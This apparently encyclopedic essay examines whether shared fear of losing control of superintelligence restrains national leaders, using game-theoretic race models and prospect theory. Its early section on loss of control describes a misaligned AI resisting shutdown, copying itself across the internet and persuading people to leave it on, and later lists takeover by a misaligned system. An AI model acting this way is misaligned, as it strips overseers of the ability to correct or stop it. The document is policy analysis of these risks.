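# Whether fear of losing control of AI deters leaders who seek dominance or accept great risks

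## The idea that shared fear of losing control can restrain AI rivals

Superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build it, and strategists have begun to ask what could stop rival states, above all the United States and China, from racing to do so first. One proposed answer is fear of the technology itself. A state that builds a system far more capable than its builders may lose control of it, and the damage would spread beyond that state's borders. Every government therefore has a reason to hold back and to want its rivals to do the same. Whether this fear restrains a government depends on its leader. A leader who puts supremacy above safety, or who expects to lose office or life without some great success, may see the same danger and go ahead.

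### Superintelligence, loss of control and decisive advantage

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the work at the center of this debate, define it as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, refer instead to economically relevant domains, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, to strategically important ones. On any of these definitions, the system could do scientific research, including AI research, and this ability gives it most of its strategic importance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. By most projections, they write,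 a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and it could put one country far ahead of the rest. Humans could also plausibly lose control during a recursion, because they would oversee very little of the work.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. The system need not be hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers train AI with rewards that only approximate what they want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

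A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. To get the monopoly, a state would have to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, for example by locating their submarines and mobile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence had devised them. Leaders' restraint depends less on who is right than on what they believe, since a leader who thinks the monopoly is attainable will be tempted to seek it and will fear that a rival might get it.

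### Punishment, denial and self-deterrence

*Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence* (Michaels, 2024) starts from the political scientists George and Smoke's definition of deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, such as destroying an attacker's cities if it destroys ours. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a strong air defense does for a bombing raid. Leaders willing to endure great harm may disregard the threat of punishment but still respond to denial, because there is little point in launching an attack that will fail.

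Self-deterrence is restraint that comes from fear of what one's own act would bring about, without a threat from anyone else. In Michaels's shorthand, B deters B, whereas in ordinary deterrence A deters B. One of his cases is a possible Soviet invasion of Iran, which worried American officials around 1980 and led them to debate how American forces might prevent it. The CIA expected the Soviets to overcome even strong Iranian resistance within 14 weeks, but then to need 300,000 to 500,000 troops to cope with guerrillas. The prospect of that occupation gave the Soviets a good reason to stay out, regardless of any American threat.

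Self-deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on the facts. Michaels recalls Robert Jervis's example of Britain in the 1930s, where leaders held back partly because they feared damage that the German air force could not have done. Mistaken beliefs can also weaken self-deterrence, since fear of a costly occupation is unlikely to stop a leader who expects the population to greet the invading troops as liberators.

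### Why a rival's project threatens a state either way

Hendrycks and colleagues reason from the position of a state that watches a rival build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it may gain a strategic monopoly and could then decide whether the watching state survives. If the rival loses control, the system endangers every state, including the one watching. The watching state therefore has a motive to stop the project before anyone knows which outcome will occur. It does not need to estimate how likely loss of control is, because even a government that thought the control problem trivial would still have to worry about the rival's monopoly.

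From this, Hendrycks and colleagues derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on datacenters. They hold that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, since advanced projects need enormous and vulnerable facilities. To keep the regime stable, they recommend that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly, place datacenters far from cities and open them to some inspection. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAD rests on retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on preemption. A rival disables the project when it begins to look like an imminent threat, and the prospect of this can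 deter even if nobody could prove afterwards who did it. Critics doubt that MAIM would work in practice. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, cites unclear red lines and limited visibility, among other weaknesses.

This reasoning produces two restraints that are easily confused. The first is fear of one's own AI, a form of self-deterrence that would apply even to a state with no rivals. It works only if the leader building the AI believes in the danger and cares about it. The second is fear of sabotage by others. This is mostly deterrence by denial, with some deterrence by punishment, since the saboteur may destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware and the exchange may escalate. It requires much less of the leader, who only has to believe that others will act and that the project will suffer for it.

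The most hopeful case for self-deterrence comes from Roussel and colleagues. They use game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if the perceived cost of losing control is high enough relative to the gains from winning. They call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it falls on both the developer and the rival, and they allow that cost to exceed the value of victory. They also hold that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements and surveys such as a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This evidence covers researchers and the public, but a national decision depends on the cost that a few officials perceive, which polls measure only indirectly.

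Hendrycks and colleagues make deterrence conditional on restricting dangerous AI capabilities to "rational actors". This is one reason they combine it with a nonproliferation program, in which states track advanced chips and guard the weights of powerful models (the learned numbers that make a model work) to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. The condition seems to mean keeping the technology away from certain kinds of organization, and it does not distinguish between national leaders by how much they would risk. In decision theory, a rational actor pursues consistent aims in light of the evidence, and those aims can include supremacy at almost any risk. Hendrycks and colleagues are aware of this difficulty, since they allow that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

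### Nuclear retaliation and loss of control compared

The idea draws much of its appeal from the nuclear precedent, though the two cases differ in several ways. Leaders of hostile states have had the means of mutual destruction for decades without using them. Luebkemeier (2025) explains that this is partly because the weapons are so destructive that even a tiny probability of nuclear war carries a suicidal risk. If losing control of AI is as bad or worse, one might expect leaders to be at least as cautious about it.

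A nuclear-armed enemy decides whether to punish, so it can issue a warning, make it more credible, and promise to do nothing if the other side holds back. An AI that has escaped control offers no such bargain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that deterrence relies on an adversary who perceives threats, weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and that a runaway AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Nobody can threaten such a system effectively, and it cannot threaten anybody before it exists, so only advisers and scientists can remind a leader of the danger.

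The most important difference from nuclear deterrence is that holding back in the AI race does not assure a state's survival, as Tan (2025) shows in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let V be the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, I the cost of the investment and p the probability that things go well for whoever moves first. Assume that the loser gets nothing. In the AI race, the first mover's expected payoff is pV − (1 − p)D − I. The state that waits gets −(1 − p)D, because an uncontrolled AI ruins it as well. The catastrophe term is in both payoffs and cancels out, so moving first is better whenever pV is greater than I. In a nuclear standoff, p is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, and a state that waits survives with a payoff of about zero. Striking first is then better only if pV is greater than I + (1 − p)D.

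In an illustrative case, p is 0.85 and I is 1. A nuclear first strike is then worth making only if the prize exceeds about 2.9 when D is 10, or about 18.8 when D is 100. In the AI race, the threshold stays near 1.2 for both values of D. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the nuclear power more careful but does not change the AI power's choice.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy its system if one's own state does not. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the earlier moment when both sides can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The main disagreement is whether a state's own pause makes the catastrophe less likely. Fear can restrain a leader if the rival would also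 pause, but even a leader who dreads the outcome gains nothing by waiting if the rival would deploy anyway.

Experts also disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, to a degree that has no real nuclear parallel. A leader in a nuclear crisis may doubt that the enemy will fire, but not that warheads destroy cities. According to ASIS International's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, some experts find loss of control of AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Roussel and colleagues set the risk of racing at 15% in their model, based on figures that vary widely: median forecasts of human extinction of around 5%, between 38% and 51% of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and an older survey with a cumulative 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. A leader who wants to go ahead can therefore cite a respectable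 estimate that supports doing so.

Leaders may also not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers, who lack concrete evidence and experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. No head of government could dismiss the atomic bomb that way after Hiroshima.

### The objection and the leaders it concerns

Even a leader who accepts the danger as real may not find it a sufficient reason to stop. The objection can be put in four steps:

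1. Shared fear of losing control restrains only those leaders who, believing the danger real, weigh the catastrophe above the prize.
2. Some leaders who believe the danger real do not weigh it that way.
3. Such a leader may command a state capable of building superintelligence.
4. So the restraint fails where such a leader is in charge.

The second step is partly a matter of common observation. *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow, 2024) assumes that each adversary is likely to have its own values, goals and propensity for risk. It is harder to say how much the leaders of major powers differ in these ways. The third step concerns very few leadership positions, since Roussel and colleagues find the necessary computing power and talent concentrated enough to justify a model with only two states. But one leader whom this fear does not restrain would be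 enough, because an uncontrolled AI would harm everyone and the least cautious builder can settle the outcome for the rest. The conclusion applies most directly to fear of one's own AI. A rival's threat of sabotage might still deter such a leader, or the sabotage itself might stop the project regardless.

Leaders can also make the same reckless decision for different reasons. Suppose a bid for superintelligence has an 80% chance of bringing supremacy and a 20% chance of ending in loss of control. If a leader values the present situation at 0, supremacy at 1 and loss of control at −10, the bid is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average. A leader who reasons from these figures and has no special taste for risk will not make the bid.

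A **dominance-seeking leader** places a very high value on supremacy over rivals. If supremacy counts for 5 instead of 1, the average becomes +2 and the bid looks worthwhile, even to a leader who is not drawn to risk.

A **risk-acceptant leader** may value every outcome exactly as the cautious one does, but prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of equal expected value. If that preference is strong enough, it can outweigh the shortfall of 1.2.

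Fear of losing control is less likely to restrain a **leader in a loss frame**. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and a leader whose reference point is the country's former greatness already sees the present as a loss. Every option looks worse than that point, but a bid for dominance at least offers a way back to it.

A **leader gambling for resurrection** chooses a risky policy because only an unlikely success would save the leader's office or life. If keeping the current policy would lead to a coup and a firing squad, the leader may value that outcome at −9 and much prefer a gamble that averages −1.2. These values reflect the leader's personal interests, and the same gamble can be worse for the country than keeping the current policy.

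Finally, a **leader who thinks the danger small** may have ordinary values and an ordinary dislike of risk, but put the chance of catastrophe at 2% where others say 20%. The bid is then worth about +0.8. This leader differs from the other four because any error is in the estimate, so better evidence could restore restraint, whereas the others might fully accept that evidence and carry on. Outsiders can find it hard to tell them apart, since a leader who has privately accepted the risk has a strong reason to deny it in public. A leader may also race without belonging to any of the five types. The players in Tan's model are risk-neutral, count the full harm of a catastrophe, and race because they expect their rival to do so.

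## When a chance at supremacy seems worth the risk of catastrophe

The leader who seeks dominance is the easiest of these to model, because simple arithmetic can explain the choice. Suppose a leader can either hold back or make a bid for superintelligence that ends in supremacy or catastrophe. The leader values supremacy at 1, catastrophe at 0, and the present balance of power, which holding back preserves, at some number r between the two. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the bid is worth 1 − p on average, so the leader goes ahead whenever p is less than 1 − r.

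A leader who puts restraint at 0.99 therefore refuses any risk above 1%. At 0.9 the limit is 10%, and at 0.2 it is 80%. The leader who accepts an 80% risk sees the present as much closer in value to ruin than to supremacy, and need not enjoy risk or underestimate the danger. In the earlier example, the cautious leader has r at 10/11 and a limit of about 9%, while the dominance-seeking leader has r at 2/3 and a limit of 33%, so a 20% risk deters only the cautious leader.

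A leader's taste for risk also changes the limit. Suppose 0, r and 1 are amounts of something the leader wants, such as power, and the leader's satisfaction with an amount x is x^a. When a is 1, the results are the same as before. When a is 1/2, each further gain in power adds less satisfaction than the last, so the leader is averse to risk. A leader with r at 0.2 then accepts up to 55% instead of 80%. When a is 2, each further gain adds more, and the same leader accepts up to 96%. For a leader with r at 0.9, the limits are about 5%, 10% and 19% when a is 1/2, 1 and 2. In these examples the value placed on the present matters more than the taste for risk, since a risk-averse leader who despises the status quo accepts up to 55%, while a risk-acceptant leader who is fairly content with it accepts only up to 19%.

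### "Better dead than Red" and Compton's limit

A leader who holds back may expect defeat by a rival, rather than the status quo that the single gamble assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat by an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning might lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If several powers took that gamble at once, the combined risk would amount to what they call "global Russian roulette".

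Fear alone can lead a government to risk losing control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop the technology if the United States does not. China's success would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. If the United States wants only to survive as an independent state, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

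Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this tolerance with a decision from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. If outcomes are judged against the present, a 10% limit implies that catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, while Compton's limit implies that it is more than 300,000 times as bad.

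Katzke and Futerman quote Compton reversing the slogan: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Their source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, published fourteen years after the test, so hindsight may have shaped the remark. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the test, so a delay would not have given Hitler the bomb. Compton's limit is evidence that someone close to such a decision can hold a very strict standard, but it is weaker evidence about a head of government whose rival is still in the race.

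### How a rival's choice changes the sum

Formal models of the AI race go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. The chance of disaster depends on the teams' capabilities, the enmity between them and what they know about one another. Knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. In this model, disaster can be no worse for a team than complete subordination to a rival. Roussel and colleagues base their case for a moratorium on a model derived from this one, but in theirs disaster can be worse than subordination.

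Their version has two states, each of which either pauses or races. A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the state's own level of safety and s′ is the rival's. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has 0.85, so if it wins it has a 15% chance of losing control. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if control is lost. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. A state also gets a boost in speed if it races while its rival pauses.

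This example assumes the harshest competition, with W at 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing, and sets σ at 0.1. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its payoff is now 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Once C exceeds about 1.6, this is less than 0.5, so the state does better by joining its rival's pause. A state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, so it prefers to pause alone only if C is at least about 8.9.

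Both thresholds have a general form. Let q be a state's chance of losing when the two states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with s at its racing level of 0.85:

- A state joins a pause if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1.
- A state pauses alone if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

A state that is behind has a larger q and so needs a larger C. With a capability gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win about 88% of contests in which both sides made the same choice. The thresholds then move far apart:

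| State | Joins a pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, at parity | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | any C | 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". At parity, a C below 1.6 puts the states in Preemption, where a mutual race is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where only a mutual pause is stable. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a gap in capability. With a gap of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

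The model measures C relative to the value of a safe win, so the more a leader values winning, the lower C is. Suppose the leaders of two equally capable states fear extinction equally, but the second values supremacy five times as much. If C is 5 for the first, it is 1 for the second. The first would join a pause, but the second would race even if its rival had paused. The first would then race too, because its C is well below the 8.9 needed to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about C to future work, but their thresholds imply that one leader who seeks dominance can turn a possible pause into a race.

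Taken literally, "Better dead than Red" means that C is zero or less, because a safe loss is worth zero when W is 1. A leader who thinks this way would never join a pause at parity. A leader who thinks the danger is small is also harder to persuade. If racing carries a 2% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for joining rises from 1.6 to about 3.5.

The frontrunner's row in the table is more encouraging. With a gap of 0.2, even a leader who considers extinction no worse than defeat will join a pause. Racing would raise the frontrunner's chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but the 15% risk of losing control would reduce the chance of a safe win to about 83%. An uncontrolled AI gives its builder no supremacy, so a leader who wants supremacy has a selfish reason to be careful when already ahead. This result depends on the model's odd assumption that somebody still wins the race when both states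 pause, so "pausing" here amounts to developing superintelligence slowly and safely. A dominance-seeking frontrunner would find a permanent ban much less attractive, because it would remove the chance to win.

### Shared ruin and an exclusive prize

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy, the rational move is to ignore the risk. On this view, states would race even if the chance of catastrophe were high, because they would regard certain defeat as worse. The essay calls the present situation a "suicide region", a term from Tan's paper, which provides the mathematics for the argument. Both works assume that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, will dominate the rest.

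Tan defines the region by two values of the prize. The lower value is the earlier example's threshold for moving first, about 1.2 for an investment of 1. Above the upper value, deployment is worthwhile in itself, even with the expected loss from catastrophe. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the upper value is about 18.8, so when the prize is worth 10, each state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper value, which widens the region.

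Believing that a rival is careless makes the problem worse. Suppose a leader thinks the home project has an 85% chance of being safe and the rival's only 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, deploying first reduces the expected loss by 10, far more than the investment of 1. This leader would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls the gain a "saviour premium" and attributes the same reasoning to heads of AI companies who say they must lead because others would be less careful. The premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so among leaders who distrust their rivals' safety work, those who most fear losing control have the strongest motive to race.

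The Lowy essay claims more than the mathematics supports, because Tan's result holds only if the rival would deploy anyway. Tan relaxes that assumption when discussing monitoring. If inspections showed that a rival was far from a working system, the threat of preemption would recede, and a state would deploy only above the upper value. The expected harm from a catastrophe would then count in full. Tan expects this restraint to break down near the end, when a state that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system. Whether leaders can ignore the risk therefore depends on how close they think their rival is. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which makes it hard to assume that a rival will deploy regardless.

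### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they count against racing. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. If both are true, they argue, the builder's rivals will foresee that advantage and may attack to prevent it. A state could avoid this only if its rivals did not grasp the technology's importance, if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win the race. The first possibility removes the reason to race, and the second is unlikely. The third requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

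The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system able to overpower every military would threaten its own builder if it escaped. It would also have to improve very quickly to gain such a lead before others could catch up or intervene, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would probably destroy the liberal democracy that its American supporters want to protect.

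They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If a dominance-seeking leader valued racing alone at 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer mutual restraint.

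Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover this leader, because they assume that states seek survival and security and do not race in pursuit of expansion or hegemony. That assumption is fair in a reply to people who want the United States to race in self-defense. But the third danger they describe, the power to override courts, legislatures and rivals at home, might give an autocrat another reason to race, even though it threatens a republic.

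Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the same turning point explicit in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND. In their model, the first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Let x be the chance that a country that keeps to the normal pace still develops AGI first when its rival accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is less, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

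Suppose that x is 0.2 and c is 5. If a leader thinks being first is worth 8 more than being second, accelerating brings an expected gain of 2.4, and restraint can hold. If the leader thinks it is worth 40 more, the gain is 12, and restraint cannot hold. Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, so ordinary returns on AI investment matter too. With a 10% chance of arrival per round, restraint in the first case lasts only if accelerating adds less than about 0.29 to a country's returns in each round without AGI. When AGI seems far off, a fairly small commercial gain can therefore be enough to end restraint, despite a large shared danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND work, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time and likewise finds that they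 could create conditions for cooperation.

A 2026 post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the same threshold as the single gamble. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be true only for someone who thought doom was no worse than winning was good.

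The limit does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a state that trusts its rival to pause does not fear losing. When trust is incomplete, fear of defeat matters. If winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%, a state that values losing at −1 should pause when it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will. A state that values losing at −5 needs about a 71% chance. Leaders who regard defeat as intolerable could still keep to a treaty, but they would demand much better evidence that the other side was complying.

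Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further, arguing in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's self-interest. They list five largely independent dangers: takeover by a misaligned system, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow its builders' intentions would remove only the first. Racing also hinders work on that problem. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it.

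Counting these dangers does not by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first take them into account, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but still give 4 to a state that races alone and 3 to each state under mutual restraint. Their case therefore relies on two further claims. One is that a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, so racing alone is not a realistic option. The other is that the prize may be smaller than it looks, because a very large lead in AI might bring domination but a small one would not, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

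Doubt that superintelligence would bring supremacy is the part of this argument most likely to influence a leader who seeks dominance, since such a leader may care little about the other dangers. The leader who values restraint at 0.2 accepts up to an 80% risk of catastrophe, but that figure assumes that a controlled superintelligence is certain to bring supremacy. If it has only a 25% chance of doing so and otherwise leaves the balance of power unchanged, the limit falls to 50%. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 29%. The leader is as ambitious as before and still accepts a frightening level of risk, but the limit is lower because the expected gain is smaller.

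### What the models take for granted

All these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues take W and C as given and treat C as objective, though they recognize that leaders act on the cost they perceive. The thresholds are also sensitive to assumptions that have little to do with fear of catastrophe. Raising technological uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A C of 3 would then put the states in Safe Harmony instead of Trust. Lowering W to 0.7, with uncertainty back at 0.1, brings the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. The model can indicate which changes favor a pause, but not which of the four worlds the United States and China are in.

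Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, and acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the countries' choices. None of these models accounts for how leaders may judge outcomes against a reference point, which would make the same gamble more appealing to a leader facing what they see as a loss.

The models also treat each state as a single actor with a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues note that governments contain many people pursuing their own goals, and that an American president's party has an election to win every four years. What is best for a country over decades may not be best for the person deciding. For example, a reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* wrote that for an aging decision-maker, building superintelligence soon could mean the difference between dying of old age and living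 more or less forever. The post's author replied that few government decision-makers take this into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The reader expected governments to start thinking about life extension at about the time they started taking the risk of extinction seriously.

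## Prospect theory and leaders who face a loss

The models of the AI race assume that leaders judge each outcome by how good it would be in itself. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and will often take more risk to escape a loss than to make a gain. If this holds for heads of government, a leader who refused a dangerous bid for superintelligence one year might make it the next because the country's position had come to look like a loss, even if the leader's goals and estimate of the danger had not changed.

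### How the theory works

Prospect theory describes how people actually choose. A person first frames the problem, which includes choosing a reference point, and then evaluates the options. The reference point is usually the status quo, but it can also be an expectation or an aspiration, and wording alone can change it. McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, recounts an experiment in which people chose between two programs against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. In one version, the first program would save 200 people and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. The other version described the same programs in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. In that version, 78% chose the second.

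A value function then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimated its shape from experiments. A gain of x has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, going from 100 to 200 changes the value less than going from 0 to 100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The typical subject would accept a coin toss that could lose $100 only if it could win at least about $202.

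People also replace probabilities with decision weights. For a gamble with one possible gain or loss, the weight on a probability p is:

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

Here c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. They treat a 5% chance of a loss as about 11%, and a 60% chance as about 52%. They give certain outcomes full weight, which makes certainty especially attractive. In McDermott's example of Russian roulette, people would pay far more to remove the last bullet than to go from four bullets to three, though each step reduces the risk by one-sixth.

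Suppose someone must choose between a sure loss of 100 and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing 200 and a 40% chance of losing nothing. The sure loss has a value of about −129. A loss of 200 has a value of about −238, which the decision weight reduces to about −123. The person therefore gambles, although the gamble loses 120 on average. They would prefer the sure loss only if the chance of losing 200 exceeded about 64%.

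With gains, the preference reverses. A sure gain of 100 has a value of about 58 and a 60% chance of winning 200 has a value of about 50, so the person takes the sure gain, even though the gamble would yield 20 more on average. The chance of winning would have to be about 71% for the gamble to look as good as the sure gain.

### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman drew these estimates from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The table gives the sure gain or loss that the median subject considered equal to each gamble.

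| Chance | Of winning $100 | Of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (average $95) | $78: avoids risk | $84: seeks risk |
| 5% (average $5) | $14: seeks risk | $8: avoids risk |

This is the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. The bottom row helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman also found no sign of a general taste for risk in the students' choices. For example, a student's attitude to risk when facing likely losses barely predicted the same student's attitude when facing unlikely gains. If leaders are similar, a record of boldness in one kind of situation is weak evidence that a leader accepts risk in general.

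A leader who is content with the country's position would see supremacy as a gain, so prospect theory predicts caution. The cautious leader in the earlier example valued the present at 0, supremacy at 1 and loss of control at −10, and so would accept up to about a 9% risk of losing control. With Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, that limit falls to about 1.5%, because loss aversion makes the catastrophe look worse and the decision weight makes it look more likely.

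If the same leader instead regards supremacy as the country's rightful place and measures outcomes from there, the present is a loss of 1, catastrophe is a loss of 11, and a successful bid only restores what the leader thinks the country is owed. This change of reference point raises the limit on the risk the leader will accept to about 6%, nearly four times as high as before but still below the 9% that simple averages would justify.

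Whether a leader in a loss frame gambles more than expected value justifies depends on how much worse ruin would be than the loss from holding back. The next table assumes that a successful bid would remove the loss entirely.

| Ruin compared with the loss from holding back | Highest risk accepted on averages | Highest risk accepted in a loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as bad | 80% | 93% |
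| Twice as bad | 50% | 64% |
| 4 times as bad | 25% | 25% |
| 11 times as bad | 9% | 6% |

The usual summary of prospect theory, that people gamble when they face losses, fits a leader who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. But a leader who thinks extinction far worse than falling behind would give even a small chance of it too much weight, so the fear of losing control could deter that leader more strongly than the models of the AI race imply.

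However, prospect theory was not designed for stakes this large. Tversky and Kahneman limit the low-probability half of the fourfold pattern to outcomes that are not extreme, and they describe their weighting formula as a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Below that range, people may greatly overweight a risk or ignore it, and the theory cannot predict which a leader would do with a risk near Compton's limit of three in a million. The theory's value function implies that a loss a thousand times as large feels only about 437 times as bad, but no experiment has tested whether this holds for the death of everyone.

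The evidence Tversky and Kahneman cite on large stakes is about winning money. In experiments in Beijing, students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, yet they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. Large rewards evidently do not stop people from overweighting small chances, but a prize of three months' income is very different from a national catastrophe.

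### Four presidential decisions

McDermott looks for the pattern in decisions by two American presidents, comparing one decision each made from a position of loss with one he made from a position of gain. She treats risk-taking as a response to the situation and puts little weight on personality. To judge a president's position, she uses opinion polls, economic figures, votes in Congress, letters, diaries and memoirs. She trusts memoirs most where they make the writer look bad. To judge how risky an option was, she compares the spread of its possible outcomes with that of the alternatives. A policy with both a better best case and a worse worst case than another is the riskier of the two, however it turns out.

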